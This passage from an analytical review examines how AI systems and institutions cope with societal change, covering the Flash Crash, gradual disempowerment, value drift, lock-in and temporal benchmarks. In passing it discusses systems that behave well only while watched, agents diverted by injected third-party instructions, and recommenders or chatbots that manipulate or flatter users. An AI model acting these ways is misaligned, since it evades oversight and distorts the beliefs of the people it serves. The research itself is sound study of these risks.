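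Plaut uses the idea even more broadly, counting a system that behaves well only while people are watching as a case of distribution shift, because the end of supervision changes its conditions. This is reasonable, but such a system could do harm in a society that had not changed. Evidence for Plaut's general claim is therefore weak evidence that social change in particular is dangerous.

The claim becomes informative when researchers name a change in advance, hold everything else fixed and check whether failures follow. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) did this on a small scale. It placed the same tasks in different surroundings, 3,678 matched environments in all, and counted the tasks that agents could no longer complete. When the surroundings included an instruction from somebody else meant to change the user's goal, agents could no longer complete 42.2%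 of the tasks. The figure could have been zero, so the finding is not true by definition. Such an instruction is closer to interference than to social change, but researchers could test agents on a new law or a new kind of customer in the same way.

The kind of change also matters. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, a larger shift does not necessarily bring a greater risk of catastrophe. A change confined to rare but important cases can be dangerous even when average performance stays the same. Liu and colleagues complain that earlier work often linked distribution shift to safety only by informal analogy, and they supply formal links between particular kinds of shift and particular safety problems. Those problems are security, fairness, trustworthiness and wider access to AI research, but not catastrophe, so the link between distribution shift and the outcome that worries Lang most still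 rests on informal argument.

### Failures that involve no shift

Plaut accepts that some failures have other causes. A fault may be present in training but too rare for testers to find, like the disaster that a trial of 1,000 operations would probably miss. Testers may also find a fault and decide it is acceptable. Developers could find a rare fault by running more tests of the same kind, but those tests would reveal nothing about a situation that has yet to arise.

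Plaut also sets aside harm that comes from several AI systems acting together when each is safe by itself. Adding more systems is a kind of distribution shift, but if each one still behaves safely on its own, Plaut does not count the result as a failure to generalize. The banks that all use one lending model are an example. If the recession produces inputs like those of earlier recessions, nothing would prompt a copy of the model to ask for help, even if it were built to do so in unfamiliar situations.

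## The view that society must be made robust, not only its AI systems

When every bank uses the same accurate lending model and all of them stop lending in the same week, no single model has failed. Some researchers conclude that society needs to be robust, as well as the systems it uses. Critch is one of them, although he gave robustness research a low rating. He notes that society creates the changing inputs it receives, and he wants the existence of human society to withstand those changes.

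To test this, researchers would have to study many models together with the people and institutions that use them, because the outputs of some become the inputs of others. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue for what they call the multiplicity thesis, that a situation with one owner and one powerful AI system would not last. Outsiders would want a share of control, and those in control might disagree about how to use the system. The developer could make money by selling copies, and rivals would build their own.

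They also describe a failure that no test of the model at release could reveal. People can live with an AI system when its developers release it, but a war later destroys much of humanity's ability to cooperate or to control the system's effects. The system then becomes deadly, although nothing inside it has changed. The same can happen on a small scale. Suppose a hospital can cope with a week's failure of its scheduling software because the older nurses remember the paper system. Ten years later those nurses have retired, and the same failure closes wards, even though the software is as reliable as it was before.

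### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes two federal regulators' account of it. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

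High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell very quickly, bought many of the first contracts. They then began passing the same contracts rapidly back and forth among themselves, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This raised the trading volume, and the program responded to higher volume by selling more, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains. In an invented example, the program sells 900 contracts in the minute after 10,000 change hands. If the traders' computers then push the volume up to 30,000, the program sells 2,700, although no new investor has arrived to buy them.

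By 2:45 the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini had almost returned to its earlier price. Many individual shares and funds fared worse, and between 2:40 and 3:00 investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40.

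The program used trading volume to estimate how much the market could absorb, which is usually sensible. That afternoon, the relationship between the two changed within minutes. This was concept drift, and the program's own sales helped cause it.

Inspecting the high-frequency traders one by one would have revealed little wrong. Kirilenko and colleagues studied E-mini transactions on that day and the three days before, and found that the relationship between these traders' purchases and price movements did not change when prices fell. But the firms that normally stood between buyers and sellers never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, and the fund was trying to sell 75,000. In economic theory, a large enough sale can crash a market even without bad news, so automation was not the only cause. The selling program also followed a fixed rule rather than one learned from data. Even so, the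 crash is a well-documented case of automated systems creating conditions they then handled badly.

### Organizations that rarely fail

The exchange had a safeguard ready before anyone knew what kind of crash would trigger it. Some organizations prepare for unforeseen failures in this way throughout their work. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) describes research on such organizations. That research began partly as a reply to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident that a sufficiently complex system with enough feedback loops cannot avoid catastrophe. Other social scientists then studied nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid to learn how their operators avoid accidents. They identified five attributes of the successful organizations, which they called high-reliability organizations,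 and Dietterich applies these attributes to AI.

Such organizations are preoccupied with failure. Their staff assume that the system can fail in ways nobody has seen yet, and that such failures are too rare to learn about from experience. They study near misses, and if nothing goes wrong for a while, they suspect they have not been looking hard enough. Dietterich wants AI systems to watch for anomalies and near misses in their own behaviour, in the human team and in the environment.

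They are also reluctant to simplify. They hire people with different backgrounds so that every event gets more than one interpretation, and they hold frequent adversarial reviews. The software counterpart is a group of diverse models, so that one model's error does not decide the outcome. This helps only if the models don't all make the same error. If a lender buys five models that were all trained on files from before the new income law, all five will wrongly predict that gig workers will default. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when many similar AI agents meet an unfamiliar case, they can all fail at once, in a way that looks like agreement to a supervisor.

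Sensitivity to operations means that a small group always follows events in detail and keeps checking whether the known inputs explain them. People can do this with an AI system only if they can understand its structure and predict its behaviour. Commitment to resilience means that teams practise handling surprises. Dietterich therefore prefers that AI systems make new plans with people as events unfold, rather than execute a fixed policy as the fund's selling program did.

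The last attribute is "under-specification of structures", which means that anyone can raise an alarm and stop work. People also spread news of an anomaly through the whole organization, in the hope of reaching somebody who understands it. An AI system in such an organization needs to model its own expertise and its colleagues' so that it can send each problem to the right person.

Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot be highly reliable. At 15 public events, police in South Wales used face recognition to catch 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants. The software also raised 2,451 false alarms, 91.3% of all its alarms. Police at a public event can have a person check every alarm, but an officer whose body camera runs the same software has no time to check when facing someone who may be armed. The software could be equally accurate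 in both settings, so testing the software alone would not reveal the danger.

Dietterich also proposes that AI systems monitor the human team for overconfidence, complacency and similar faults, and have the power to halt operations. This proposal is less convincing, because a monitor that learned to recognize complacency from past teams could misjudge a team that is adapting sensibly to new conditions.

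It is also uncertain how far these practices can be extended. The US Navy adopted them on its Aegis cruisers, which carry an automated defence system, after one of the ships shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard. Dietterich does not report how much safer the ships became. Critch and Krueger take the research to suggest that people can run hazardous systems for decades without incident, but they ask whether anyone could do so indefinitely with an AI technology that humanity could not stop. Banks that all use one lending model also lack the shared command and training of a ship's crew, and each may not know that the others depend on the same model.

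### Pressures that no single organization controls

A careful organization may also lose business to careless ones. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch describes processes that tend to reach the same end whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Changing the whole group's mind may be easier than keeping one friend away from the restaurant. Similarly, Critch thinks that correcting or shutting down one AI system or company may not stop a dangerous trend, because the trend itself is robust.

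In Critch's main story, companies buy software that automates management, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another faster and faster until they no longer need human workers, and regulators cannot follow what they are doing. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to show in court that anyone has been harmed. Eventually the companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. The ending stays the same because companies face the same competitive pressure in every version.

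The retellings explain the idea well, but they are not evidence that the ending is likely. They also don't isolate competition as the cause. In each version, training has given the companies opaque objectives that conflict with human survival, so badly aligned AI causes part of the damage. If every company's AI faithfully served its shareholders, the shareholders would presumably tell it not to use up the water they need. Critch could answer that each company's shareholders get all of its profits and bear only a small part of the harm. He and Krueger point out that countries keep emitting carbon for a similar reason.

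*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people in order to function. The second reason is easier to overlook. For over a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to pay for labour. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Ideas that ruin the communities that adopt them tend to disappear with those communities. If AI takes over most human work and thought, all of these ties weaken, even if each AI system does exactly what its user asks.

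The institutions would then be out of distribution. Everything people know about how governments treat their citizens comes from a world in which governments needed them. Kulveit and colleagues remark that this need is hard to recognize as a source of good behaviour because nobody has ever seen it absent. Their closest comparison is with states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and can become less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is imperfect, since Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy.

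Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one institution can be relied on to keep another in check. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state depended less and less on them. The remedy would work only as long as the state continued to act in their interest, and military and economic competition with other states would put pressure on it to automate too.

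Kulveit and colleagues argue more convincingly that people would lose influence than that the loss would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that it would be permanent only if people never again had a realistic way to regain influence. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to fear this, such as automated police forces that could prevent any uprising, but these describe a distant and extreme stage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while society changes around it. If failing institutions could no longer support AI research, the process might stall before people lost all control.

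### What researchers have built and tested

A bank that monitors its lending model after release normally checks the model's accuracy. On the views above, people should also monitor society. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, the complexity of legislation, and how much popular culture people still create. Nobody has settled exactly what these figures should detect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone.

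Researchers have begun monitoring how AI affects individual users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones in which Claude could give users false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over actions that ought to express their own values. Severe cases of the most common kind, false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but a service with ten million conversations a day could still have thousands of them.

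In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why. Different kinds of people may have started to leave feedback, which would be a covariate shift in the monitoring data. Monitors of society can therefore mistake a change in how data is collected for a change in society, as the lender did when a change to a form looked like a boom in gig work. Users also gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than usual, so a developer who relied on ratings would not notice the problem and might make it worse when training the next model.

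The study covers one company's product and one conversation at a time, so it can't show whether any institution is losing control. Sharma and colleagues suggest how individual conversations might affect institutions. People will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with fully autonomous AI. If those teams win business while their work reflects their members' values less and less, the economy will drift away from what people want.

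Incident reporting depends on good records. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), the regulators published preliminary findings on the Flash Crash within two weeks and a full report in less than five months. Investigators could trace what happened because all E-mini trading took place on one exchange, which logged each trade's accounts and time to the second. No comparable exchange logs the actions of AI agents that work across many companies, and the companies may not even know what they all depend on. In a seminar talk on AI agents, Woods (2025) described how a single breakdown in Amazon's cloud service on 20 October 2025 cut off critical services for many organizations that seemed unrelated.

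Researchers have also begun to study how groups of AI agents fail. According to the newsletter article *More Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, Mert Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of such groups into poor specification of the task, poor coordination and poor checking of the result, and then built groups that were more robust. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, propose borrowing from the science of human organizations. For example, a medical system can give each agent a specialty, like the departments of a hospital, or give each agent one step of a standard procedure. The second design makes errors easier to trace. They count an organizational principle H as an improvement on a baseline H₀ if a system S scores better with it on average over a set of tasks T:

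E_T[R(S; H)] > E_T[R(S; H₀)]

Here R is the measure of performance. The result holds only for the tasks in T, so to test robustness to societal change, researchers would have to repeat the comparison on tasks from later years. That would still test only a team of agents, not the society around it. *System level safety evaluations* proposes a broader test, not yet run, in which groups of AI systems would put institutions under coordinated pressure and researchers would see whether people still end up with accurate beliefs.

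Institutional design has produced the fewest results, although the stock market offers a small example. After the Flash Crash, the SEC worked with exchanges to limit how far a single share's price could move before trading paused. The limit protects the market whichever program starts the selling. For society as a whole, Kulveit and colleagues suggest compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to evade it. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. Daniel Filan, commenting on Critch's post, pointed out that established companies sometimes capture their regulators and use the rules to keep out competitors.

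### Whether existing institutions could do the work

Christiano doubted that this programme needs much new technical research on AI. He replied to Critch that if developers can make an AI system do what one person wants, they can use the same methods to make it serve an organization. People could form companies and governments as they do now, and those bodies would use AI. AI systems that represent individuals could also take part in markets and democracies, or help negotiate agreements. Christiano accepted that serious problems would remain. He considered improving institutions in anticipation of AI one of the most important tasks anywhere, but he did not think computer scientists were the best people for it. As a technical contribution, he favoured making AI relatively better at the tasks that help guide society.

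Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful assistant does not automatically make society healthier, and could speed up its destruction. He wants AI systems to "fit into" society as well as serve their users. To fit in, they must be transparent, and people other than their users must be able to see that they are beneficial and fair. Otherwise, he expects people to fight over what the systems are doing and the risk to humanity to rise. He thinks this kind of design is necessary to bring existential risk below about 3% or 1%, though he did not say how he reached those figures.

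Sammy Martin, another commenter, thought it was too early to assume that AI requires the same reforms as good government in general. Martin suggested that experiments with groups of AI agents might reveal a harmful form of coordination that a specific new regulation could prevent. Christiano agreed that it was too early to say.

The Flash Crash gives each side some support. The mutual fund presumably had a price below which it did not want to sell, so a program that served its owner better would have slowed down as prices fell, and the market would have been safer. That favours Christiano. But the pause that ended the fall was part of the exchange and did not depend on any trader's program being well designed. It was an institutional safeguard, as Christiano would recommend, but engineers had to build it in software because no official could have stepped in quickly enough.

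## The view that human values and judgement are tested by the same change

Christiano's reply to Critch relies on AI systems that do what people want. Such systems help only if people keep wanting sensible things as AI changes the world. Some researchers doubt that they will, because people, too, formed their values and judgement in particular conditions that may not last. An AI system could then follow its users faithfully and still do harm.

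### Dai's argument

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, set out this argument in 2018. Machine-learning systems tend to fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. AI might give people so much power, or such unfamiliar choices, that their moral development could not keep up. They would then get no answer from their values, or one little better than chance.

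This can happen without anyone intending it. A helpful system searching for what a person most wants might find something the person cannot resist, such as a much stronger version of video-game addiction. When a user asks for help with a moral question, it might produce an argument that is wrong but very persuasive. Dai accepted that people would invent new addictions without AI, but expected AI to speed up such inventions more than it speeds up people's understanding of how to handle them.

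Dai also worried about deliberate manipulation. An attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target now holds the desired values or acts on them, but a defender has no such test because it is unclear how to tell manipulation from useful information. People could protect their values by cutting off all outside contact, but then they would stop learning from one another.

How worrying this is depends on how wide a range of situations people can judge well. Dai thought that people probably behave sensibly in only a small region of possible situations. One researcher replied that people can reason explicitly, which has worked well in environments very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai answered that reasoning and intuition do check each other, but that both can be wrong in the same direction, and suggested Nazism and cults as possible examples of people exploiting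 this. The researcher's reply is convincing for slow changes, which leave time to argue and see results, but weaker for fast changes and for arguments that a machine has selected for persuasiveness.

People also disagree about which human faculty to trust. Dai counted moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms. A commenter with the username cousin_it felt that reflection is dangerous and gut instinct is the safeguard, because gut instinct makes people object when a grand theory of society calls for killing a whole class of people.

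A more basic objection is that a classifier can be wrong about a photograph because there is a fact about what the photograph shows, but human values are themselves the standard, so it is not obvious what they could be wrong about. But the argument doesn't need an objective morality. People have views about their own judgement, and many would not want to make a large decision while drunk or under pressure from a salesman. A change in someone's values is suspect by their own standards if it came about in a way they would have rejected beforehand. This covers addiction and trickery, but not cases in which people had no settled view beforehand.

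### When a concept comes apart

In *“Generalised” models*, Stuart Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian in the 1980s who was both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. Such a person could be loyal to Croatia, Yugoslavia and communism at once. After Croatia declared independence in 1991 and war followed, loyalty to Croatia and loyalty to Yugoslavia required opposite actions. The person's earlier convictions, however strong, did not determine which loyalty to keep.

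Armstrong calls this model splintering. In his account, a model of the world consists of some features, the situations in which the model is valid, and probabilities that connect the features. When people or machines move to a more detailed model, they have to restate their old rules in terms of the new features. Let R be the old rule, E the old situations and E* the wider set that the new model covers. The rule splinters if there are two simple, natural restatements R₁ and R₂ such that

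R₁(x) = R₂(x) = R(x) for every x in E, but R₁(x) ≠ R₂(x) for some x in E*.

It also splinters if no natural restatement exists. Armstrong's full definition allows small errors, and he admits that it depends heavily on words such as "simple".

Suppose that in 2015 an email company trains a filter to deliver only messages "written by a person". Of 1,000 messages, 700 come from people and 300 are anonymous bulk mail. For each of the 700, a person typed the words, decided what to say and would take responsibility for the message, while none of this is true of the bulk mail. Because the three always occur together, the developers have no reason to ask which one they mean by "written by a person".

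Ten years later, most people write with AI. Of 1,000 messages, people type 200 themselves. AI drafts another 500, which people read and approve. AI assistants send 100 more on standing instructions, for example to move a dental appointment, and their owners are responsible for these messages but haven't read them. The remaining 200 are anonymous bulk mail. The filter should deliver 200 messages if "written by a person" means that a person typed the words, 700 if it means that a person decided what to say, and 800 if it means that a person is responsible for the message. In 2015 all three readings would have delivered the same 700 messages, so the old data can't show which is right.

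The training data for Plaut's coffee robot also didn't settle what it should do, but its owner could have told it not to break the vase. The email company's customers may not have an answer. A teacher who wants pupils' own words cares about who typed them, while a tenant who complains to a landlord in a second language cares about being heard. The old rule served both, so nobody had to decide which mattered more. Splintering differs from goal misgeneralization in the same way, because in goal misgeneralization the system pursues the wrong goal but its developers know which goal they meant.

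Armstrong's older examples include the principle that women should be protected. In middle-class Victorian England, being a woman came with legal and social restrictions, such as having no vote. Armstrong asks how badly things would have gone if Charles Babbage had completed his mechanical computer as an AI and programmed it to protect women. A machine that followed the rule as Victorians understood it might well have kept women from voting in order to protect them.

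### Holding on and following along

Babbage's machine would have erred by keeping to the norms of its training period. The opposite error is to follow people's values as they change, even when the system itself helped to change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes both errors with the same mathematics.

Standard methods train a system to collect as much reward as possible, using one fixed function to score its actions. Carroll and colleagues let the scoring depend on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. It can change over time, partly because of what the system does. Designers then have to choose whose evaluation counts. If s is the situation and a the system's action, two of the options are

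initial reward: Σₜ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

real-time reward: Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The first scores every step by the person's initial values, and the second scores each step by the person's values at that moment.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want this, but if he became a conspiracy theorist he would want more. Under real-time reward, the first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so the total over H steps is 100(H − 2), compared with 0 for leaving him alone. When H is at least 3, the highest-scoring plan is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Recommender systems that learn by trial and error from clicks have an objective much like this one.

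Under initial reward, which judges outcomes by the values Bob held when the system learned them, the system leaves him alone if he starts with ordinary views. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist at that point, the best plan is to keep him one, and to persuade him again if he changes his mind. Regular retraining may not change this, because Bob says he is happy as he is each time the developers ask.

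Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. Judging everything by the person's final state ignores their earlier objections, so the system is free to change them. They think the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings resembles this, which may help to explain why chatbots flatter. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave unusually many thumbs-up to conversations that could distort their beliefs or values, which fits this explanation. A system that looks only one step ahead has no incentive to change someone for the sake of later reward, but it will still choose clickbait.

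Bob is a thought experiment, and evidence about real systems is limited. To see when models acquire values and whether they keep them, *Value Drifts* (2025) measured the stances that language models take on topics such as abortion at different stages of training. Models acquired their stances when developers trained them to imitate example replies. Later training on people's choices between replies changed the stances very little with any of the three algorithms tested. If this holds for larger models, a developer who updates only the later stage may leave old values in place. However, the two sets of choices used were general-purpose, so data chosen to change a stance might change it more.

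*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) collected participants' moral judgements over several sessions and trained a separate model on each person's answers. If someone's values change after training, the model's errors should increase over time. For one group of participants, errors increased in three of four settings, and the result in the fourth narrowly missed statistical significance. Developers usually treat inconsistent answers as noise and average them, but if some of the inconsistency reflects a change of mind, averaging mixes the old view with the new one.

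*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a worried employee who keeps working on a report with an AI assistant. The assistant takes the continued conversation as a sign that the employee would rather finish first and rest afterwards. The paper argues that some drift of this kind remains even if the user is perfectly rational, but it offers only a framework, without measurements.

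### The lock-in hypothesis

The two errors can reinforce each other when a model learns from millions of people who are also learning from it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that widely used systems could anchor people to values that are slowly becoming obsolete. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) tried to model this process and find it in real data.

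Their mathematical model has N agents, one AI and N − 1 users, who all estimate an unknown number. Each user makes noisy measurements and consults the AI, which forms its view from what the users believe. The AI gives each user's belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. The users treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own earlier opinions twice. They settle on a false answer with certainty if

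(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

The reason is that confidence circulates between the AI and its users. The AI adds up the confidence of N − 1 users at weight λ₁ and returns the sum to each of them at weight λ₂, so every round trip multiplies it by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If the product is 0.9, the recirculated confidence shrinks and new measurements eventually prevail. If it is 1.1, the recirculated confidence keeps growing while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the first guesses eventually outweigh the evidence. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the product past 1. Millions of users would not automatically do so, because people trust each member of a crowd less than they trust a friend. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

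The researchers then used a small language model to simulate 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority", a copy of the same model that could see all their opinions. On all four topics, opinions eventually clustered near one extreme. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but the researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and, unlike real people, they all ran on the same model.

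The real data were 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree and measured how widely they were spread. For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, diversity fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers also looked for sudden bends in the trend when a new version of a model replaced the old one, since most other influences change smoothly. On their main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three replacements they could study. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

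They call this early-stage evidence, which is fair because the measure tracks what people write about, and people can write about fewer subjects without agreeing more. People may also use a new version for different things. The researchers suggest a randomized experiment in which a browser extension alters a chatbot's replies, which could separate these explanations.

### Learning from nine centuries of moral change

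If keeping fixed values and following people's values as they change both fail, a system might try to predict how values will change. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym* to test this approach. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and trained two language models, one small and one large, on text from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. These 18 models stand in for the people of their time. Researchers can use a moral questionnaire to represent each model's values as a list of 19 numbers and measure how similar two centuries are.

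An AI system then moves through the centuries and faces three challenges: tracking each century's values, anticipating later ones, and interacting with the simulated people so that each side influences the other. One kind of system retrains on the current century's preferences, while another uses preferences from earlier centuries to forecast later ones and trains on the forecast. For example, if simulated people preferred the second of two answers in one century (−1) and the first in the next (+1), a straight-line forecast for the following century is +3, a strong preference for the first.

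The straight-line forecast did not score highest in any challenge. A forecast that fits a curve sometimes did, depending on how the researchers trained the system. With one common training method, simple retraining scored slightly higher than the curve at tracking (7.03 against 6.68) and anticipating (31.7 against 30.1), with the straight line in between. The curve scored highest when influence ran both ways (39.0 against 36.7 for retraining). With another method, the curve scored highest in the first two challenges but damaged the model so badly that it could not complete the third. Qiu and colleagues describe the results as exploratory.

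The simulated people also still sound modern, because they all began as Llama 3, a model trained on modern text. When the researchers asked the thirteenth-century version how God and the king were related, it described what is often the case "in many monarchies", as a modern encyclopedia would. The texts are overwhelmingly English. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge a deeper limit, which is that moral progress often depends on new concepts, while a forecast can only strengthen or weaken preferences about existing ones. In the email example, the old questionnaire would cover whether to deliver messages written by a person, and no trend in the answers would show that there were now three separate questions.

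### Which changes to follow

Moral change is not always progress. Qiu and colleagues call their approach strictly value-neutral, with no prior assumption about the direction of progress, but two of their three challenges give more credit for resembling later centuries. Similarity to the twenty-first century can count nine times in a score, compared with only once for the thirteenth. Most readers will be content with this weighting because they hold twenty-first-century values, but the same test built from German texts of 1900 to 1940 would have rewarded a system for anticipating Nazism.

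Carroll and colleagues show why mathematics alone can't supply the missing standard. Suppose Bob's system offers him lessons instead of conspiracy theories. He is prejudiced and hates them at first, but later values them and is glad he took them. Every number in the example can stay the same, yet many people would now approve of the influence because of what the lessons teach and how they persuade, which the formula doesn't include.

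One way around this is to compare people's values with those they would have had if the system had done nothing. This separates the system's influence from changes that would have happened anyway, but it gives up the chance of improving on the values people would otherwise have had. A commenter in the discussion *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* points out that as AI spreads, it becomes harder to work out what people would have valued in a world without it. The commenter adds that the same change can count as corruption in one ethical system and improvement in another.

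Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test, which allows a system to influence someone only if every version of the person that could result would rate the outcome at least as highly as inaction. This avoids choosing between the versions, but in Bob's case it permits only leaving him alone. Similarly, if the email filter delivered only messages that are acceptable under all three readings, it would deliver 200 and block 600 that are acceptable under at least one.

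Armstrong's remedy is for the system to notice that its rule has splintered, then act cautiously or ask. This suits the filter well, since it needs only two answers to settle all 600 cases, one about drafts that people approve and one about messages sent on standing instructions. But, like Plaut's method of asking a mentor, the remedy works only as well as the people who answer, and Dai argues that they may be out of distribution too. Another participant in the discussion of Dai's argument suggested that systems could defer to people in some safe environment, or to an idealized version of them, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as safe or ideal.

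*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that developers measure and govern how AI affects the way people form preferences, instead of matching a system to the preferences people already have. This effect is easier to measure than to govern, because a company can record how far its users' opinions move without deciding whether the movement is good, but governing the effect requires that decision.

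Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because, even without a theory of which wishes count, people manage to help friends whose wishes change. They hope AI assistants can learn similarly acceptable compromises. A friend's misjudgement affects one person, who has other friends to consult, but a widely used assistant would make the same compromise with millions of people at once. It would also do so under commercial pressures that, as Carroll and colleagues note, often conflict with users' well-being.

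## How much AI systems lose as society changes

People who disagree about whether robustness matters for long-term safety disagree partly about how quickly AI systems get worse as society changes, which researchers can measure. If a system loses a few points of accuracy over several years, people have time to notice and replace it. Lang's worry about a world that changes faster than people can correct their systems is more pressing if a system becomes useless within months. Researchers measure the loss by training a model on data up to a certain date and testing it on later data.

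### Losses over several years

Yao and colleagues did this for six tasks in their Wild-Time benchmark. Models had to tell male from female students in the school portraits, classify land use in satellite images, predict which patients would die in hospital, predict which would be readmitted within 15 days, sort news headlines into 11 categories, and identify a research paper's field from its title. For each task, the researchers trained models on data from before a dividing date and tested them on later data. The training portraits were taken before 1970, for example, and the training hospital records ran up to 2013. The researchers also held back 10% or 20% of the earlier examples and tested the models on those for comparison.

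| Task | Years covered | Score, same period | Score, later period | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School portraits | 1930–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
| Satellite images | 2002–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 |
| Return to hospital | 2008–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| News headlines | 2012–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
| Paper titles | 2007–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 |

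The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for hospital deaths, where the score is the chance that the model rates a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. Guessing would score 50 on that measure, and the hospital model lost 44% of its advantage over guessing. The portrait model's errors rose about tenfold, from 2 in 100 to more than 20. Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20%, but with ordinary training the drops in the table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the same-period scores.

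The loss does not always grow with time. It grew for the satellite images and hospital records, but the portrait model did better on students from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s. That model was right 79.5% of the time on average, but only 63% of the time in its worst year.

These figures don't show how much a typical system loses, because Yao and colleagues included only datasets on which performance fell substantially, and they preferred gradual changes to sudden ones. The benchmark shows that ordinary drift can substantially reduce performance, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

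### Preparing a model in advance

Two families of methods try to prepare a model for data it has not seen. Let ℓ(f(x), y) be the error of a model f on an input x with correct answer y. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over n training examples. Importance weighting, the correction that helped the lender when only its mix of applicants had changed, minimizes a weighted average instead:

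(1/n) Σᵢ [P_use(xᵢ, yᵢ) / P_train(xᵢ, yᵢ)] ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The weights give each kind of example the same total influence it would have in data from the time of use, so Liu and colleagues describe the weighted average as an unbiased estimate of the error at that time.

Weighting makes the estimate noisier. With the lender's weights of 2.5 and 0.625, a standard approximation gives 1,000 files about as much information as 640 equally weighted ones. If gig workers had risen from 1% of applicants to half, each of their old files would get a weight of 50, and the 1,000 files would be worth only about 40. A more basic problem is that a hospital training a model in 2013 doesn't know what P_use will be in 2019. For complicated data such as photographs, nobody can write down either distribution. Some methods therefore choose weights in other ways, for example by training a simple model first and giving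 more weight to the examples it gets wrong.

Distributionally robust optimization needs less knowledge of the future. The developer specifies a set Q of distributions that might occur, and training looks for the model that does best under the worst of them:

minimize over f: max_{q ∈ Q} R_q(f)

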